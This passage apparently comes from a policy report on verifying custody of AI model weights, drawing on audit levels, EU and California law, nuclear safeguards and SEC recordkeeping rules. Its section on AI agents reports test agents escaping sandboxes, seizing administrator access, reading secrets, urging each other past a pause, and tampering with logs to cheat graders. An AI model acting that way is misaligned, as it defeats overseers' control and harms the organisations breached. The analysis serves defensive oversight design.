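Social ties matter less for a custody check than for a judgment about risk, because much of the check is matching receipts with log entries, which another reviewer can repeat. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a more serious weakness. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, a developer hiding a forbidden transfer could dismiss its reviewers, though it would then have to explain their departure publicly.

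OpenAI works with several outside teams, but on narrower terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behavior such as deception. Both teams could complete this work without learning how many copies of the weights exist.

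OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, should bring in more auditors. According to Anthropic's summary, its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January 2027. Those standards would be a natural place to require an inventory of weights. Without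 that requirement, an auditor hired under the accord may have no duty to count copies of the weights.

### Redaction by the party under review

An outside reviewer often publishes only what the developer permits. In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish a post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A review that needs the developer's approval is almost useless to a regulator investigating that developer, because the regulator cannot tell whether the reviewer found no problem or the developer blocked the finding.

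In October, Anthropic gave up the power to veto METR's publications, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Sizov, 2026). The company can require redactions only in narrow, preset categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

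METR conducted its first high-access reviews under broader terms, which let Anthropic redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

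Anthropic's redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot examine the evidence, however, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

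A developer could use a sensible redaction rule to remove the crucial evidence in a custody dispute. The entry that proves a forbidden transfer would also name a storage site, and developers have good security reasons to keep storage sites secret. A reviewer who can report that "one redacted entry contradicts the custody record" still shows the regulator where to look. The right to describe redactions therefore matters more here than a shorter list of permitted redactions. OpenAI's assessors have some of this protection. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, but Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

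A cosigned log can make redaction less damaging. The reviewer could publish the position and hash of each redacted entry, along with an inclusion proof. If a court later obtains the text, it can confirm that the developer hasn't replaced the entry the reviewer read. Each entry would need to contain a long random number, because outsiders could otherwise guess likely texts until one produced the published hash. The regulator should receive the unredacted report either way.

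### How much deception an audit can detect

A reviewer who can publish everything may still have begun by assuming that the developer was honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that state how far an audit relies on such assumptions. It also lists model theft among the risks that an audit should cover.

| Level | Typical length and rough cost | Could it catch a deliberately false custody record? | When it might be ready |
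|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | No, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements | Already in use |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | It finds carelessness, but can miss sophisticated fraud and lasting concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Usually, unless somebody has compromised the monitoring or several parties collude | Possibly early 2027 |
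| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Yes, as far as the verification technology reaches | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the upper two levels depend on large investments that would have had to begin soon after January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Either level might catch a developer that has honestly lost count of its copies, but would offer little protection against one that lies about them.

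AAL-4 is the only level whose description mentions tamper-evident logging. It also requires several independent audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections, and specialists who take hardware apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn a bounty for disclosing a theft or computing power missing from the accounts. An externally witnessed log would give the imagined developer one part of an AAL-4 audit. If the developer advertised the log as proof of honest custody, it would be claiming a level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible at the time.

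### What the law requires developers to state

Europe and California both require developers to make statements about the security of their weights, but neither gives outsiders a continuous record of every copy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for something close to a custody record, a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where unreleased model parameters are stored. Signatories must keep protecting the weights until they publish or securely delete them, unless the model is weaker than one that anybody can already download.

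The registry is internal, so the regulator doesn't automatically receive it. Signatories report on their security measures to the EU's AI Office and must document how they follow the code if asked. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within days. The code defines exfiltration as access or transfer by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor". If the developer's leadership approved the forbidden transfer on 3 March, the developer could argue that nobody unauthorised was involved and that it had nothing to report. The code counts senior management among possible insider threats, but it treats them as a danger the company should protect itself from. The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

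California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes risk from the way a developer stores a model, if that risk could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A lie about where the weights are could therefore break the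 law, but a false figure that affects neither catastrophic risk nor compliance with the framework probably would not.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. California's SB 53 covers an unauthorized transfer of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, although an online summary, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, lists any such transfer as reportable. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer whose weights are stolen may therefore have nothing to report in California if no one has been hurt, while the EU code requires a report. When a California report is due, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists its contents as the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to attach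 any log entries.

The legislature's analysis also mentions an exemption for false statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A cosigned log would help determine whether it applies. If the log recorded a second copy of the model a month before the developer told the state that only one existed, the developer could hardly claim it had no way of knowing. Without such an entry, the state would have to find the copy and then show that the company's leaders knew about it.

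## How nuclear safeguards and securities rules check a suspect record-keeper

Governments keep the records of their own nuclear material, and stockbrokers keep the records of their own trades, so regulators have long had to deal with custodians who might falsify their accounts. Nuclear inspectors handle theft from the custodian and lying by the custodian under separate documents. US securities regulators have long planned for brokers that alter their books, and in 2022 they reconsidered how much of the remedy an outsider must control.

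### A thief in the plant and a state that diverts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, also advises governments on guarding plants and material against thieves and saboteurs, including employees. This advice is in its *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), known as INFCIRC/225. The government is the defender, and the advice binds it only if it has agreed to that in a treaty. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, reports that the text is under revision.

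The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, treats the government as the suspect. It is the template for agreements with countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspections under these agreements, called safeguards, aim at "timely detection" of diversion, which means taking nuclear material out of peaceful use, either for weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors don't have to show what missing material was for.

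Under nuclear safeguards, the suspected government still keeps its own records. It must run a national accounting system, keep the records for at least five years, and report each month's changes within 30 days. The International Atomic Energy Agency then checks the records against its own measurements.

Those books list theft as one of several reasons an inventory can shrink, along with exports and accidents. A government that believes it has lost material must report the loss without delay, and the agency may send inspectors to verify the report. Verification matters because a government could report a diversion as a theft. A developer could likewise blame an intruder for a copy it had sold, so a report of stolen weights shouldn't end an inquiry into the developer.

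### The material balance

The agency's main tool is a calculation much like balancing a shop's till. The US Department of Energy gives the formula in its glossary:

```
MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE
```

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is calculated as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE. PB is the physical stock at the beginning, X is everything added since, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the stock that should be there according to the books. The plant's operator takes stock both times, the government reports the figures, and inspectors verify them.

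Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 37. Its books show 103, but the year-end stocktaking measures 102.6, so 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for.

If the plutonium is in countable items, such as fuel rods, the records should match the inventory exactly, and any gap needs an explanation. A plant that dissolves and mixes its material will almost always show a gap, because its measurements are slightly imprecise. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the expected measurement error. If the standard error is 0.3 kilograms, a plant with nothing missing would show a shortfall of 0.4 kilograms or more about one year in eleven. A shortfall of 3 kilograms would be ten times the standard error and almost impossible to explain by chance. But a plant a hundred times larger, with equally precise instruments, would have a standard error of 30 kilograms,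 so 3 kilograms could go missing without standing out.

A dishonest government can also falsify its records. After taking 3 kilograms, it could make the accounts balance by recording a 3-kilogram shipment that never took place. The agreement makes this harder by requiring the accounts to list differences between the shipper's and the receiver's figures separately. For exports above a small amount, the government normally has to notify the agency two weeks before it packs the material.

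The balance cannot detect material that never enters the books. A government that secretly produces 3 kilograms and leaves them out of both PB and X gets the same MUF as an honest one. This is equivalent to leaving an access to model weights out of the log.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors' own instruments

Because the balance has these gaps, the agency also uses seals and cameras. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes seals as a way to contain material and cameras as a way to watch it. If the agency's seal on a container is intact, inspectors have good reason to believe the contents haven't changed since they last measured them.

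The agreement also lets inspectors take duplicate samples, bring their own equipment and check the calibration of the plant's instruments. Without these checks, a government that controls the scales could make any material balance appear correct, just as a developer that controls the capture points can decide what its log contains.

Inspectors normally give between 24 hours' and a week's notice, but may carry out some routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. A government can reject an individual inspector, but repeated rejections are referred to the agency's Board of Governors. The government can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design documents on its premises instead of taking them away. A developer that wants to keep its storage sites secret could make the same request, which would protect the secret while still letting the reviewer see the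 evidence.

The system operates on a large scale. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

### North Korea's 1992 declaration

On 4 May 1992, North Korea gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material. It reported a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the radioactive waste from the process. By July the results had begun to contradict the declaration.

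In a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993), the agency's director general compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that don't match. The composition of the waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium pointed to waste that inspectors had not seen. The samples also suggested several operations instead of one, but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The director general added that governments often make mistakes in their reports, and that closer investigation normally clears them up. Months of questions did not clear up the discrepancies in North Korea's report.

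Another party then gave the agency satellite pictures of two sites to investigate. Two agency officials had already visited one of them, which their hosts described as a one-storey building. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, somebody had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it. Plutonium is easy to conceal because a few kilograms are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

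The agency asked for explanations, operating records and informal visits to both sites. When these efforts failed, it formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first it had sought at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and objecting to the agency's use of a third party's information. The Board of Governors declared access "essential and urgent", and on 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

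On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea breached the agreement by denying access to information and places. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons, though it did not find that any had. A regulator of model weights could likewise penalize a developer for refusing an inspection, without having to prove that a hidden copy exists.

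The finding did not settle what nuclear material North Korea had. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) describes how the country disabled the agency's seals and surveillance. Thirty years after North Korea made its declaration, the IAEA (2022) still could not confirm that it was correct and complete. Inspectors can use seals and samples to expose a false record, but someone else has to compel the custodian to correct it.

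Iraq had run a secret weapons program despite its safeguards agreement. That case and North Korea's convinced the IAEA that it also had to look for undeclared material. It needed more legal authority for some of the new measures, so in 1997 its board approved a model protocol that countries could add to their agreements.

### Brokers' records and the outsider who can reach them

In Rule 17a-4, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells brokers how to preserve their records. A broker that has cheated its customers has a reason to change these records, because they can show what it did. For years, brokers that kept their records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM).

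Brokers complained that they kept these expensive copies only to satisfy the rule. The SEC's examiners usually asked for records from the brokers' everyday systems, which are easier to search. But the SEC (2022) explains that its staff would ask for the WORM copy if they suspected alteration. Similarly, most reviews never need a cosigned checkpoint, but a disputed review may depend on it.

In 2022 the SEC gave brokers an alternative to WORM (write once, read many) storage, which prevents records from being altered. They can instead keep an audit trail, which allows alterations but reveals them. *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) says the trail must include every change and deletion, when it happened, who made it if a person was involved, and anything else needed to recreate the original record.

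Several commenters asked the SEC to require only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because it wanted a standard that examiners could test by checking whether a broker can produce the original version of a changed record. A regulator could test a weight-access log just as directly by picking an entry from last year and demanding its text, along with an inclusion proof under a checkpoint that a witness cosigned at the time.

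The rule also required each broker to engage a third party that had access to its electronic records and promised in writing to help regulators download them if the broker failed to do so. The third party did not have to judge whether the records were true.

The SEC originally proposed to replace the outsider with a senior officer of the broker. Firms had argued that giving an outsider access to client information exposed them to leaks and cyberattacks. The security company NCC Group objected that the outsider gives brokers a reason to cooperate, because regulators can get the records without the brokers' help. The SEC eventually let brokers either keep using an outside party or designate an executive officer with access to the records. The officer can appoint two deputies and three technical specialists but remains responsible.

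The SEC's 2022 decision suggests that a regulator can secure access to records by relying on a firm's executive officer instead of an outside custodian. For a weight-access log, this is good enough when the suspect is an intruder or an engineer, but it offers little protection when the company's leadership is under suspicion. Brokers are also easier to check than AI developers, because the customer or firm on the other side of a trade usually has its own record of it. When a copy of model weights never leaves the developer's buildings, there is no counterparty to hold a second record, so a regulator would be unwise to adopt the SEC's more relaxed option for a developer's custody record.

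Using witnesses would address part of the brokers' complaint, because an outsider that holds only hashes cannot leak client information. But the hashes could not replace a deposited copy of the entries.

The SEC made a similar adjustment for cloud providers, which had said they could not promise to hand over records that their customers controlled. They may now promise instead to facilitate regulators' access as far as they are able, and not to obstruct it. The promise also covers access by the trustee who winds up a failed broker. A developer's cloud provider could promise the same for the access log, though this would be of little use if the developer held the only decryption key.

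### Why no balance can reveal a copy

Suppose the imagined developer applied the nuclear formula to its best model. It starts the year with 12 declared copies, makes 5 and deletes 4, so its books list 13. Inspectors visit every declared site and find 13, so the MUF is zero.

If an executive had a fourteenth copy made and sent abroad in March, the inspectors would still find 13 copies and the material unaccounted for (MUF) would still be zero, because copying weights, unlike removing plutonium, leaves nothing missing from the site. The balance would reveal a lost disk, or a surplus copy that inspectors found on the premises (13 recorded − 14 found = −1), but it cannot show that no other copy exists.

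A hidden copy of the weights is therefore more like the plutonium North Korea never declared than like plutonium missing from a store, except that copying leaves no bulky waste to reveal it. The other safeguards tools still work, to different degrees.

| Tool | What it shows about plutonium | What it would show about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | A removal larger than the measurement error | A lost or surplus copy at a declared site, but no copy elsewhere |
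| Seal | The material is probably still in the container | Nobody has opened the container to copy an offline disk since the sealing; nothing about earlier copies |
| Camera | Movement of material and people | Movement of disks and people, but not copying over a network |
| Inspectors' measurements | Quantity and composition, within an error | The exact model, by its hash, unless somebody has changed even one weight |
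| Receiver's records | A false or missing shipment | The same, if the receiver is honest |
| Search of undeclared places | Waste and equipment that are hard to hide | A portable drive, if inspectors are lucky |

A seal is most useful for a backup in a vault. If inspectors confirm the hash, seal the disk in its container and find the seal unbroken a year later, they can be fairly confident that nobody copied that disk in the meantime. A seal on a running server gives much less assurance, because someone can copy the weights out over the network.

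### What inspecting weights would involve

Recent proposals for verifying international AI agreements focus on AI chips, which are harder to duplicate than weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking them. A stolen model is of little use without chips to run it, and a chip moved to another building is missing from the first. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately if they allowed the visits. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

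They also describe a balance for computing time. A data centre records what its chips did, and verifiers check the record, for instance by rerunning some of the jobs. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Such a balance is much less sensitive to someone running a hidden copy. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a one-terabyte model, and running them all month takes 11,520 chip-hours, or 0.16 percent of the total. Verifiers would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of the chips' time to rule this out, and even then they would not detect a copy that was stored on a disk but not running.

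Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep the weights inside one closely monitored data centre with strong security. They also expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to help. Most of their other mechanisms need years of development, and they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a capable state.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, describes a more detailed design for rival governments that expect each other to cheat. Network taps in the data centre record the traffic to and from its AI servers. The operator stores this traffic, and the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. The verifier later selects random samples, which the operator must submit to an isolated system on site. That system reports only what both sides agreed in advance it could reveal.

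The hashes work much like a witness's checkpoints, because the operator cannot change its account after sending them. But the taps also create the record, so the operator no longer decides what goes into it. Applied to a weight-access log, this would mean the developer no longer controlled the capture points. A tap on the outgoing lines would have recorded the imagined developer's forbidden transfer of 3 March, unless the weights left on a disk or over an untapped cable.

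Cankaya therefore treats physical security as a requirement. Guards or cameras would watch the perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, and every device they touch. Sensors would monitor for radio or sound signals that could carry data out. Seals would be only one layer of defence, since a capable state might learn to defeat them. All this should cost less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware's price, and ideally less than 1 percent.

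Cankaya suggests that such a system might require developers to give an independent body a hash of every model version they save during training. If an exact copy later turned up in the wrong place, investigators could identify the version and check whether the developer had declared it.

The system can deter cheating without catching every violation, because a cheater who needs to stay hidden loses if it is caught once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. If a developer would lose 200 times as much from exposure as it would gain from a forbidden transfer, any chance of detection above half a percent deters it.

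That calculation holds only if a detected mismatch leads to a penalty. Cankaya points out that cheating, a faulty memory bit or a software error can all make a hash fail to verify, and that the verifier can't tell which from the mismatch alone. An operator has less to fear if it expects to pass off cheating as a malfunction. But a verifier that treats every malfunction as cheating will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how an investigation will proceed and end. North Korea's agreement had such a procedure, which ended in a finding about refused access, but the amount of plutonium was still unknown.

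## People and systems that fit more than one threat model

Nuclear inspectors can plan for thieves and for lying governments in separate documents because the two are fairly easy to tell apart. At an AI developer, one suspect can have the powers of an intruder, an insider and the developer at different times, or several of them at once. Five kinds of suspect fit the three definitions badly. At the imagined developer, they would have these powers over the weights and the log:

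| | Intruder with staff credentials | Log administrator | Executive | AI agent | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log's host | No | Yes | By giving orders | Only by breaking in | If the log runs on its machines |
| Valid credentials | Stolen, but they work | Usually | By giving orders | Yes, for its task | For its machines, perhaps not for the weights |
| The signing key | No | Often | By giving orders | Only by breaking in | If the key is stored there |
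| The capture points | No | Sometimes | By giving orders | Only by breaking in | On its own machines |
| The rules on what to log | No | In practice, through the settings | Yes | No | Partly, for its own copy |

### An intruder with an engineer's password

An intruder who tricks an engineer into typing her password into a fake login page can use her account to copy the complete weights. The log entry contains her name, a plausible purpose and a destination the intruder chose. The witnesses cosign it as usual, and it looks like the work of a dishonest employee. The developer needs its insider-threat reviewer to flag the entry as suspicious.

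The engineer can help the reviewer because she knows she did not make the copy. If the developer sends each employee a daily list of the bulk copies made in their name, she can report the false one within a day. With 50 bulk copies a day and 25 people who make them, the average list has two items. The list should reach her through a channel that her account doesn't control, because the intruder could otherwise delete it from her inbox. A guilty engineer could also deny having made a copy. A signature from her hardware key would help show whether she made it, although an intruder who controls her laptop might trick her into signing his request.

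Stolen accounts also weaken the evidence from double approval. An intruder with both people's credentials can make a request and approve it himself, in which case both people are innocent. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several engineers at a leading AI company.

The officers in this scenario study how the company filters its training data, then plant text in public code that will pass the filters and make the next model write software with hidden flaws. They don't copy the weights, so a weight-access log would not reveal the attack. The log could help against another attack that worries Banerjee and Aarne, in which someone replaces the legitimate weights with a poisoned version. Changing the weights is an access event, and the hash of the new files would differ from the one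 the developer recorded after training.

An intruder with a stolen password is still an outsider who has broken in, so the definition of an outside intruder doesn't need to change. But a witness will not notice him, so the developer should expect the account's owner or a reviewer to do so.

### The administrator of the log

In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer, stole gigabytes of data from his employer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* calls the employer "Company-1". Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud services, identifies it as Ubiquiti, which makes wireless equipment.

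Sharp administered the company's Amazon cloud. To hide the theft, he changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed session files to make colleagues seem responsible. In January 2021 he joined the team responding to the breach. Meanwhile, posing as an anonymous hacker, he sent the company a ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. When the company refused, he published some of the files.

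After FBI agents searched his home in March, Sharp presented himself to the press as a whistleblower. AppleInsider's *Ubiquiti massive data breach 'catastrophically worse' than reported, says whistleblower* repeats his claim that outside attackers had used credentials stolen from an employee's password manager. When Ubiquiti said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer information, Sharp replied that the company had failed to keep the logs that would show it. Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20 percent, a loss of more than $4 billion. Sharp also tried to get regulators in the United States and abroad to investigate the company.

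Sharp, an insider, made up an outside intruder and then accused Ubiquiti of misleading the public. The company could not easily use its logs to refute him because he had interfered with them.

Unlike an ordinary insider, an administrator like Sharp has most of the developer's powers, even though the developer is his victim. If the administrator of the imagined developer's log cuts its retention period from a year to one day, the text of about 20,000 entries remains and the text of more than 7 million disappears. The hash tree can keep growing without the deleted text, so all three witnesses continue to cosign.

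A reviewer would notice the missing text as soon as she requested an entry from last month, but to recover it she would need a copy on a system where the administrator has no account. The developer should also log every change to the log's own settings and send those entries to someone who does not report to the administrator. Hardware keys would stop the administrator from blaming a colleague by renaming a file.

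The evidence against Sharp included records he could not change. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, he connected through a service that hides a user's internet address, but an outage at his home briefly exposed his real one. Investigators also had a record that he bought the service in July 2020, months before the theft. He told them someone else must have used his PayPal account. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to three charges, including lying to the FBI, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

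The definition of an insider should therefore cover only people who can misuse their access but cannot change the record of it. When an administrator can change the record, investigators should treat the log as they would if the developer were the suspect, even if the developer is honest and wants the administrator caught.

### An executive who can override the controls

Banerjee and Aarne consider executives especially dangerous insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence reviews of their own conduct. *AI Integrity* is mainly concerned that a chief executive could secretly make a powerful model loyal to himself, but the same powers would let him take a copy of the weights. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence of what can happen when concentrated power lacks accountability.

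Executives seldom run the log themselves, so they have to give orders, and everyone who carries one out can later testify about it. Junior engineers, by contrast, can reach the weights directly, and their actions attract less attention within the company.

It can be unclear whether an executive's act counts as the developer's. Suppose the imagined developer's chief technology officer has the weights copied on 3 March for a company he secretly owns, and tells the security team to leave the copy out of the log. The next custody record is due on 31 March. If the head of security informs the board, and the board reports the copy to the regulator, the officer was an insider and the developer was his victim. If the board knowingly lets the false record go out, the developer has lied.

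An executive is hard to assign to one threat model when the board never finds out what he did. One possible test is whether he acted for himself or for the company, but access records are weak evidence of motive, as the judge's ruling on Linwei Ding's espionage charges showed, and he may have acted for both reasons.

The board and the regulator need different answers. To the board he is an insider, so it can use any company record he had no power to change. The regulator received a false statement from the developer, even though the directors did not know it was false. The regulator should therefore check the statement as it would if it suspected the whole company, and consider the directors' innocence when it decides on penalties.

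The developer can make such a copy harder to hide by recording each override as a separate event. In an emergency, the key broker would still release the weights on an executive's order, but only after logging the order with his signature and sending the entry to a reviewer who reports to the board or the regulator. The executive could act quickly, but someone outside his control would know about it.

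For the regulator's purposes, "the developer" should therefore include any executive who can falsify the company's official record in a way that no colleague can correct.

### AI agents with valid credentials

In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environments and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the test answers.

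The agents started out much like insiders, because OpenAI had given them credentials for an internal software service. Within about ten weeks of first misusing that service, agents had administrator control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's own security monitoring tool. A witness for the weight-access log should therefore be outside the developer's network, where agents that take over internal systems cannot easily reach it.

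In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. Some tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring program would accept their cheating. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors see, and there was little sign that the agents wanted to deceive human reviewers. So an agent may have a reason to falsify a record even if it has no interest in stealing weights.

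Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential. In a weight-access log, such a credential would not show which job accessed the weights, just as a "maintenance" account whose password forty engineers know would not show which engineer did. Each agent needs its own credential, which should expire when its task ends.

For an agent, the purpose field should contain the task that a person assigned before the agent started. A reviewer can hold a person to her stated purpose, but an agent generates its own statement of purpose, and its aim may change along the way. One agent at OpenAI noted that its group had "diverged" from the original task. If an agent accesses weights that the assigned task doesn't require, the reviewer should count this as misuse, whatever reason the agent gives.

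The reviewer could also read the agent's written reasoning, a kind of evidence that human thieves rarely leave. OpenAI's models wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scoring program, though future models may be less explicit.

The approver has to be a person. One agent paused after recognizing that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised. If the log accepted approvals from agents, that message could have counted as an approval. A person cannot consider every agent's request separately, but she can approve a task in advance, with a time limit and a list of permitted weights and destinations. The device that holds the decryption key can then block everything else.

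Researchers disagree about whether such agents are insiders. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat", though their draft standard contains no measures specifically for misaligned models. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents separately from insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, consider the risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. They note that most official definitions of an insider refer to a person or personnel, so existing programs may not cover AI.

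The definition of an insider as "a person whom the developer has given access" also leaves out AI agents, and should say "a person or program". But agents differ from employees. Two copies of the same model may share a flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two engineers, and the threat of prison doesn't deter agents. Thiergart and colleagues' description fits best because it counts agents as insiders without treating them like staff.

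The aftermath also showed how hard it is to keep a complete custody record. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the family of research models involved. Although it had every reason to find all the copies, it had missed another saved version from the same family, which it later found and shut down on 29 July.

### A cloud host with its own copy

A cloud company that runs a developer's model is a business partner, holds a copy of the weights, and could steal them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have an interest in competing models. Habryka raised this problem on the forum LessWrong in a dispute about Anthropic's security policy. The policy promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined by their access to systems that process model weights.

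Habryka understood Anthropic to include executives at its cloud providers in the excluded group, "insiders". He objected that readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. A respondent from Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that a data-centre executive could more or less walk up to the machines.

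They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Habryka guessed a roughly 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The respondent thought executives were unlikely to agree to it unless AI became far more capable.

What a host can access matters more to the design of a log than what it is permitted to do. Physical access may not help the host much if the chips decrypt the weights internally and the host cannot open the chips. But if the decrypted weights pass through ordinary memory, the host may be able to copy them without creating an entry in the developer's log.

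A host's billing records are independent evidence against the developer, but they are no use when the host is the suspect. A host also should not act as a witness for a log that runs on its own machines, since it could alter the log and then cosign the altered version.

A host can also be a poor trustee for the decryption key, even though requiring its share guards against a dishonest developer. If the host stores the encrypted weights and also rents out the machine that holds the developer's share, it may be able to combine that share with its own and decrypt the weights alone. The developer should give the host's share to a different cloud company.

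A licensee runs the model on its own machines, so the developer's log may contain nothing after the entry for the original transfer. If one of the licensee's engineers later steals the weights, she is an insider to the licensee but an outsider to the developer, and the developer's witnesses have nothing to check. Every organisation that holds a copy therefore needs its own log, with at least one witness that both it and the developer trust.

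The third definition should therefore cover any custodian, meaning any organisation that holds a copy of the weights and reports on it. A host that conceals an extra copy then falls under the same threat model as a developer that does.

### Classifying suspects by their powers

The amendments lead to one rule: classify an actor by the powers he held at the time of the act, not by his employment. An investigator would apply it to each act separately:

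1. List which of the five powers the actor had at that moment.
2. If he had only valid credentials, use the log as evidence and ask whether the access was proper. This covers ordinary insiders, most agents, and intruders with stolen passwords.
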